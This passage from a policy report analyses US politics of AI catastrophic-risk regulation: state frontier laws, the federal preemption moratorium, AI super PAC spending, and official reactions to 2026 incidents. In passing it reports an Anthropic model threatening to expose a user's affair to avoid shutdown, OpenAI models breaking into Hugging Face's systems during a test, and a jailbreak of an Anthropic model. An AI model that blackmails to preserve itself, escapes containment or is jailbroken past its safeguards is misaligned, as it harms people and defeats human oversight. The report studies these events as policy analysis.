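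Some opponents didn't change their position. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 53 partly because it would encourage other states to regulate AI, a concern that softening the bill's duties could not have resolved. A software trade group said the new bill had the same problems that had led to the veto, according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*.

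The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that the Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favor. That version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiener added those requirements over the summer. In September, the Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8 and the Assembly approved it 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so most of the eight opponents were probably Republicans.

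The bill was about catastrophic risk both times, so it probably lost those votes because of the added duties. But national Republican leaders had spent the same summer attacking state AI laws, which may also have influenced some of the eight.

### Stricter bills, broader support

New York's RAISE Act won votes from most Republican state senators despite the strict duties it placed on developers. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored it. As passed in June 2025, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Republicans held 22 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of them voted for it.

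Governor Kathy Hochul then softened the RAISE Act with amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York governors can negotiate amendments before they sign a bill, and the consultancy MultiState had said in October 2025 that Hochul might use this power to bring the act closer to SB 53. Matching laws would help the states answer the complaint that they were creating a confusing "patchwork" of rules. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had asked Hochul to veto the bill, but she did not.

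Illinois's AISMA requires annual audits by outside organizations, which neither California nor New York does. The Illinois Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to WAND, and the House 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the five senators who voted no were all Republicans. Given the number of Democrats in each chamber, at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted yes.

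OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. California's law already applied to them, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. Apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A third similar law added little to the companies' obligations and made a single national standard more likely. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers were pursuing such a standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". An OpenAI representative told a state senate committee in April that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

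The audits were the exception. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could carry them out, which addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and Anthropic, according to Capitol News Illinois. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could therefore pass an audit by following a poor plan and still release a dangerous model. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

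The Illinois sponsors used frightening language. Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, said it dealt with "the most catastrophic risks" and talked about a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a water utility. Republicans still voted for the bill, although nothing shows that the talk of mass casualties persuaded them.

| Bill | Duties beyond disclosure | Final votes | Industry | Governor |
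|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Audits, shutdown ability, no unreasonably risky releases | About 3 to 1 in both chambers | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic tentatively in favor | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Few | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7 | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI noncommittal; Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | No unreasonably risky releases | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | NetChoice opposed | Signed after softening, December 2025 |
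| AISMA (Illinois) | Annual outside audits | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor; TechNet worried about audits | Signed, July 2026 |

Across the four bills, the governors' decisions match the duties each bill imposed and the positions companies took more closely than they match the bills' wording. Legislators' votes are harder to explain, since New York's Republican senators backed a strict bill almost unanimously while some of California's turned against a mild one.

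These cases have serious limits as evidence. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states, so Republicans couldn't have blocked the bills and risked little by voting for them. New York and Illinois also copied much of California's text, so the three laws are not fully independent tests. And all four bills passed their legislatures, which few AI safety bills do. MultiState counted 1,102 bills related to AI in 2025, but only a dozen, in nine states, were about AI safety, compared with 320 about deepfakes. Illinois was only the third state to enact an AI safety law, so most of that dozen must have failed, and the reasons they failed might be more informative than the reasons these passed. A vote on the same text in a state that Republicans control would be better evidence still.

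### The moratorium that nearly passed

Most of these laws might not exist if Congress had passed a ban it considered in 2025. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. As a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes.

Senators first weakened the ban by making it a condition for receiving federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure. In late June, Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes both changes. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it shortly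 after 4 a.m. on July 1.

The lopsided vote misrepresents how senators felt about state AI laws. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had proposed. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the broader budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had fought the moratorium, as saying that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. Once its supporters knew they would lose, they had little reason to go on record in favor.

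### What its opponents feared

The moratorium's opponents came from almost every part of American politics, but very few said they were worried about mass casualties or loss of control.

| Opponents | Main reasons they gave | Mass casualties or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Chatbots that groom children or encourage suicide | Not a main theme |
| State legislators and attorneys general | Scams, deepfakes, discrimination, lost jobs, state powers | Not a main theme |
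| Republican governors | States' power to protect their citizens | Not a main theme |
| Musicians and other artists | Copies of their voices and likenesses | Not a main theme |
| Civil rights groups and unions | Unfair decisions on jobs, housing and health care | One clause in a long letter |
| Populist conservatives | The power of Big Tech, states' rights | Marjorie Taylor Greene, vaguely |
| Anthropic | Too little openness about what models can do | Yes |

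The state legislators were the group most evenly balanced by party. The 260 signers of their letter to Congress were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reported that they wanted to keep their power to deal with harms such as deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job displacement.

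Demand Progress and more than 100 other organizations sent the letter that came closest to describing the catastrophes covered by the frontier laws. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) is mostly about discrimination, children and consumer protection, but near the end of a list of possible abuses it mentions "cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons". The signers included Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR and Encode, which campaigns for frontier safety laws. The two sides of the scholars' dispute over present and future harms could work together on this letter because both wanted states to remain free to pass laws.

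The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to attack the moratorium as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closer to expressing a fear of losing control of AI. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, and after the Senate vote she said "humans are safe for now", as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. But she also objected that the moratorium violated states' rights, and she had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium.

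Dario Amodei made the most direct argument based on loss of control. In a *New York Times* essay on June 5, he described a test in which a new Anthropic model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He asked Congress for federal transparency rules instead of a ten-year freeze on state rules, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported.

People may not have written to Congress about what they feared most. Encode and ARI, which both campaign on catastrophic risk, helped organize the state legislators' letter, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. They presumably thought that warnings about scams and threats to young people would attract more signatures than warnings about rogue AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests would also suggest. So fear of catastrophe may have motivated some of the organizers but brought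 in few of their allies.

An alliance like this can protect frontier safety laws, but it is fragile. Cruz's compromise offered exemptions to the people who cared most about children and artists. But exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics thought this condition would undermine the exemptions. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language". If Cruz had offered the exemptions without that condition, she might have stuck to the deal, and Congress might have blocked laws like SB 53 while leaving Tennessee's protections for singers in place.

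Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the handicap argument. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York from handing our future to Communist China". Their conservative opponents mostly accepted that America had to beat China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the two sides just had "different prescriptions for doing so". Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, thought the "differentiating factor" was hostility to Big Tech. If he is right, the argument failed because these conservatives distrusted the companies that would benefit.

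### The White House tries again

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. More than 290 state lawmakers objected (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*), as did 36 attorneys general from both parties (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Congress passed the defense bill without the ban.

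In December, Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order that told his administration to list burdensome state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with such laws. Trump argued that heavy regulation could stifle the industry while it faced competition from China. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid or make it too expensive for the state to keep. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed AISMA the following spring.

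By June 2026, the idea had returned to Congress in a narrower form. The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the *development* of AI models for three years, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led 203 legislators from 42 states in opposing it. The legislators again warned about harm to children, workers and communities, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

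A ban on regulating model development threatens laws like SB 53 much more than laws on deepfakes or employers' use of AI. Legislators who cared only about the latter therefore had less reason to fight this time than in 2025. Yet 203 legislators still opposed the ban, which suggests that many also wanted to defend the states' powers in general.

### Money and the campaign against Alex Bores

Campaign money may explain this fight better than differing ideas of catastrophe do. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI, with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, supports candidates who want safety rules.

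Leading the Future did not yet exist when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act or when the Senate rejected the moratorium, so it could not have influenced either vote. Newsom signed SB 53 even though the group existed by then. Hochul may have softened the RAISE Act because she feared the industry's money, but her interest in matching California's law explains the decision equally well.

Lobbying predates these committees, and it probably influenced SB 1047. It was less effective in the moratorium fight, where technology companies, trade groups and venture capitalists lost to a coalition that included parents and school superintendents. Some technology companies, however, had opposed the moratorium.

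The most visible spending came in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores because of his work on AI regulation, and pro-safety committees spent $19 million for him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member, who led 39 to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026).

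Bores's loss does not show that the $8 million spent against him defeated AI safety. His supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. On election night, he told the two groups of donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

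The race was also not typical. AI committees had spent about $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June, including nearly $28 million from the pro-safety side. About two-thirds of the pro-safety money had gone into this district. The race was also the only one up to then in which the two sides had opposed each other. Elsewhere, the committees mostly backed incumbents, who usually win anyway, so their win records show little about their influence.

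Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the committees are trying to influence other politicians as much as voters. Leading the Future's message is that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will face expensive attacks, and Public First Action's message is that those legislators will have help. Bores said after his defeat that powerful people had wanted "to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. If the warning works, evidence of it will be hard to find, because it will be bills that legislators decided not to introduce. The warning did not stop Illinois legislators from passing AISMA a few weeks before the primary, when Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was well under way. But they had OpenAI's support, so they may not have expected an attack.

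## Before and after the AI incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 suddenly gave officials in Washington something new to react to. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with selected organizations. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. If frightening events change how officials think about AI, their words and decisions should differ before and after these two.

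### What officials said before and after Mythos

Several members of the Trump administration had mocked fears about AI. David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. When the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attacked censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

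On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the big banks to warn them about cyberattacks (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). A month later, Bessent said that "our charge in the U.S. government is maintaining safety" (The Daily Signal, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further, saying the administration might have companies release new models only once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026).

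| Official | Before Mythos | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | Dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" | Warned AI companies that cyberattacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Attacked regulation "under the guise of national security" | Restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds |
| David Sacks, adviser | Mocked the "doomer industrial complex" | Warned of a "cyber weapon" but still opposed licensing |
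| Donald Trump, president | Revoked Biden's order on safety testing | Rejected an order on voluntary testing, then signed a similar one |

Vance and Lutnick changed their language the most. Bessent and Hassett had not been among the administration's main voices on AI, so there are few earlier statements to compare with their later ones.

These officials came to fear mainly a cyberattack. Goldman noted that the new push for testing had less to do with existential danger than with immediate risks to national security. An official could therefore take Mythos seriously without conceding that the "doomers" had been right about losing control of AI.

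Using Vance's Paris speech as the "before" also makes the change look larger than it was. In July 2025, nine months before Mythos, the administration's AI Action Plan called for government tests of frontier models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026. Officials were expanding testing they already did but had rarely publicized.

The date of the change is uncertain too. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) puts their questioning of technology executives a week before the release. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes Vance as alarmed on a call with much the same executives, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says Mythos prompted the call. If all three reports concern one call, Vance must have known about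 the model before the public did. That is quite possible, since Anthropic had been discussing it with the government, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out.

### An order Trump rejected and then signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Someone familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

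Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all lobbied Trump against the AI executive order. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and delay new models, and that a later president could make it compulsory.

Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026) compared the texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found the same opening language and ban on mandatory licensing. One change was that companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, down from 90.

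This comparison is more informative than most because the description of the danger stayed about the same while Trump's decision changed, so the wording can't explain much of the difference. Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)), but the draft he had opposed also forbade one. The shorter review explains the change better because it cut the longest possible delay by two-thirds, which weakened the handicap argument.

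Trump was also under pressure from the other side, so this isn't the only explanation. In the week he rejected the draft, more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The order he signed provided for some testing but didn't give the government power to approve models. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried that officials would use it to gain control over AI companies.

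The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "national security considerations" and makes the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough to cover. The NSA must base that decision on a classified test of the models' cyber abilities. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help design a biological virus, or one that resisted human control, unless that model was also good at hacking.

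Another part of the order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This does little about break-ins that an AI carries out without anyone telling it to, because federal hacking law generally requires intent.

Treating AI as a security matter also made secrecy easier to justify. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test results (Budd 2026). In early August, officials showed companies the final voluntary testing framework but did not let them photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Hugging Face breach had been public for about two weeks by then, and the framework still had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

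### Export controls on an American model

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it shut down both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

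Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that another company had found in Fable. Sacks said it could make a "cyber weapon" work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

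The national security rationale gave the administration a legal tool that a general concern about AI safety would not have. Under export control law, the Commerce Department can require a license by sending a company a letter, without first seeking public comment. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and considers the legal basis plausible, though uncertain for people who only use a model over the internet.

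But export law is a poor fit for the danger Sacks described, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy. Export law also let the government act without explaining publicly what would make a model safe enough. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the supposed military intelligence risk. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities, which made it harder to tell whether it was acting for security or as part of its long feud with Anthropic.

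Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to this suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. An official can support restricting a company's model out of hostility to the company, without becoming more worried about AI.

Nearly 150 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to reverse the order. Their organizer, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the order set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). This was a handicap argument against a measure that the government had itself justified by fear of China and Russia.

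The department lifted the controls on June 30, and users began to regain access the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). AI researchers use that word to describe a system that does what people intend. A model aligned in that sense could still serve a Chinese user well, so Lutnick seems to have meant something closer to loyalty.

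### Rogue AI, negligence or a security failure?

Republicans and Democrats both blamed OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach. Fifteen state attorneys general were among the harshest critics. All were Republicans, according to Whitford (2026) in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and promised to protect citizens from those who put profits ahead of safety. They told OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could do so responsibly.

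A week later, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the breach (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They raised "potential negligence" by OpenAI, the possibility that a "rogue AI model" had defied human commands, and the implications for national security. They asked 23 questions, including whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing and whether OpenAI had followed its own Preparedness Framework. They also wanted hearings and federal rules.

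Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, after OpenAI published a report on the breach. He called the company's handling of its test "reckless" and demanded answers to 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he also cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said he would look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop. Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on AI legislation, wrote to Altman around the same time about the agents' "rogue operations" (Blumenthal (2026)).

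| Who | How they described the breach | What they asked for or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Republican attorneys general | Corporate misconduct | Preserved evidence and a halt to advanced hacking tests |
| Casar and 28 other House Democrats | Possible negligence and a possible rogue model | Logs, hearings and federal rules |
| Hawley, a Republican | Recklessness, with existential risk in the background | Answers and internal documents |
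| Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat | A failure of security and monitoring | A briefing |
| Trump | A reason to consider controls, but not to fall behind China | Possible controls |
| Kate Klonick, a law professor | Ordinary carelessness that OpenAI presented as technical power | Incident reports, audits, liability and rules for internal tests |

The writers' jobs explain these descriptions at least as well as their parties do. Attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection laws, described misconduct. Ogles and Ramirez, who lead a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, described weak security. Hawley, whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, had an obvious reason to ask about the worst that could happen.

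Ramirez signed two very different letters within ten days. On July 31, she and Ogles wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist" and did not mention negligence (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)). On August 10, she signed Casar's much angrier letter, which no Republican signed. Further incidents had come to light by then, and members of Congress often sign letters that someone else's staff drafted. Still, the difference suggests that partners can shape a letter's wording, and that a group of Democrats could go further than the briefing request on which a Republican and a Democrat could agree.

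A White House official told Reuters that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business, *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). A week later, Trump said "we're looking at controls", but he did not want restrictions that meant "all of a sudden we come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He had given the same reason for rejecting the May draft. The breach seems to have made him more willing to mention controls, but not to accept any that would put the United States behind China.

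Some critics objected to the alarming descriptions themselves. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement", because a company that admits its models are dangerously powerful is also telling customers that they are powerful. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's grandest claims, and worries that lawmakers who believe the hype will demand a kill switch when they should be making companies run their tests properly. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen likewise called the breach a "foreseeable governance failure" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026).

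Klonick is right that a company's carelessness needs a different remedy from an uncontrollable machine. But one event can involve both, and careless supervision matters more when a model does things nobody asked for. Alarming language also led to proposals other than kill switches. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Casar warned of "absolute disaster" and asked for independent testing and mandatory incident reports, which are close to Klonick's own proposals. The attorneys general, who mostly blamed the company, wanted to halt a whole category of tests.

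The breach also gave opponents of strict safeguards an argument. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help, which one security expert blamed on "overzealous security guardrails" in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Ogles and Ramirez raised the same concern. People worried about dependence on China could therefore conclude that AI companies needed to loosen some safeguards.

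### Events, words and other causes

Mythos appears to have changed the administration's behavior more than the breach did, even though Mythos had not attacked anyone. One explanation is that security officials were already familiar with the threat of hackers targeting banks and water plants, but not with that of a model acting on its own. Another is that by July the administration already had an order and a testing framework, and could treat the breach as another reason to continue them. The breach also did little visible damage, whereas Mythos suggested how much damage others might do.

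Many of those who reacted most strongly to the breach already wanted regulation. Hawley had introduced his bill to test advanced models ten months earlier, and Casar had called for laws to slow AI down. The breach gave them a new argument or a chance to press an old one. The earlier views of the fifteen attorneys general are less clear, and their letter demanding evidence from one company does not commit them to supporting a federal law.

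Sacks is the best example of an official whose words changed while his policy stayed much the same. After Mythos, he argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies (Tech Policy Press). He had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In June, he accused it of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, but he still opposed licensing. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles also resisted Hassett's drug-approval comparison, writing that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

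The midterm elections may also have mattered. White House officials were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the vote, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. That concern would have made them more receptive to warnings about hacking in 2026 than in 2025, regardless of what Anthropic announced.

Republican voters were also anxious about jobs and their children, and many people objected to data centers near their homes, as Kahn noted. These worries can explain why the White House wanted to look active on AI. But Mythos is a much better explanation for its choice of classified hacking tests, which do nothing for a worker who fears layoffs or a town that doesn't want a data center.

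Political donations may explain why the administration did not do more about the breach. Bannon and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, both blamed its closeness to the technology industry. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied committee, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife in 2025 (The Jerusalem Post). But donations had not stopped the administration from asking OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

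### What the comparison can't separate

A before-and-after comparison measures an event's effect only if nothing would have changed without the event. Suppose six of 20 officials called AI dangerous in February, eight in March and ten in April. Comparing March with April would suggest that Mythos changed two officials' minds, but the number had also risen by two the month before. Estimating what April would have looked like without Mythos would require a control group of similar officials who had not heard of it. No such group existed, because all similar officials, including those in the White House, had heard of Mythos.

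Other events make it hard to isolate the political effect of the Hugging Face breach. Trump made his remark about controls a day after AI company employees published their Pacing the Frontier letter, and Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) presents his comments as a response to both the breach and the industry's calls. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies. When House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings, they cited incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of "a much larger catastrophe", and added that AI threatened millions of jobs, according to MeriTalk. It is impossible to tell from their letter how much of its urgency came from the Hugging Face breach.

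The quotations are a biased sample, too. Reporters ask officials about AI danger mostly after incidents, so the number of worried remarks would rise even if nobody had become more worried. Officials who reverse a position are also more newsworthy than those who repeat one.

Researchers could do better by tracking the same officials' statements month by month and comparing the topics they warn about. If the share of officials who warned about AI hacking rose by 30 percentage points after Mythos, while the share who warned about AI and jobs rose by 10, the extra 20 points might be due to Mythos. This comparison works only if the two shares would otherwise have risen by the same amount and Mythos had no effect on talk about jobs. Both assumptions are doubtful, since an official who starts to worry about one danger from AI will soon hear about the others.

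Even that study could not separate the effect of the breach from the effect of the words used to describe it, because most officials learned of both together. OpenAI announced the breach as an "unprecedented cyber incident", and within a day others were calling it a warning shot or a control failure.

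## Which federal measures won sponsors from both parties

Members of Congress who sponsor a bill have to identify a danger and propose a remedy, so sponsorship is better evidence of an alliance than a speech or an open letter. It is still much weaker evidence than a vote, because a senator can sponsor a bill to please constituents or open a negotiation, and may never have to defend the result.

The table covers 13 federal measures since 2024 that deal with an AI catastrophe in at least one of the four senses. Eleven had sponsors or leading supporters from both parties. In early December 2026, only the controls on chip exports to China were close to becoming law.

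| Measure | Sponsors' main meaning | Tool | Sponsors | Status, early December 2026 | Handicap argument from a named opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on extreme AI risks (April 2024) | Mass casualties | Licensing of frontier models | Romney, Jerry Moran (R); Reed (D); King (I) | Led to the next bill | No clear case |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Mass casualties | Safety review before release | The same four and Hassan (D) | Expired January 2025 | No clear case |
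| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) | Mixed | Protection for employees who report dangers | Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley (R); Coons, Klobuchar, Schatz (D) | Introduced, not law | No clear case |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Mixed | Compulsory federal testing | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D) | Introduced, not law | No clear case |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Mixed | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, with preemption | Obernolte (R); Trahan (D) | Led to the FRONTIER Act | No; industry cited trade secrets |
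| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Mixed | The same, plus emergency suspension | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Introduced; Trahan has a new version | No clear case |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Loss of control | Emergency shutdown | Nathaniel Moran (R); Lieu (D) | Introduced, not law | No clear case |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (July 2026) | National defeat | Information sharing among companies | Banks, Latta (R); Schiff, Whitesides (D) | Introduced, not law | No clear case |
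| Chip export controls in the defense bill | National defeat | Ban on selling the best chips to China | Banks, Cotton, McCormick, Ricketts (R), with Democratic support | Leaders agreed to include them | Yes, on behalf of chipmakers |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Mixed | Duty of care and power to block models, with preemption | Cruz, Thune (R); Klobuchar (D) | Still a draft | No clear case |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (late 2026) | Mixed | Audits and power to block models | Trahan (D) | Proposed | No clear case |
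| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Loss of control | Government evaluators, binding standards, limits on pace | Maloy (R); Jacobs, Beyer (D) | Discussion draft | Too new |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Loss of control | Approval before release | Schiff (D) | Introduced | Too new |

### Early bills with Republican sponsors

In April 2024, four senators proposed a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The framework covered AI that helped someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It left out unemployment, bias and machines that act on their own. The proposed remedy was still strict, since developers of frontier models would have needed a license before release.

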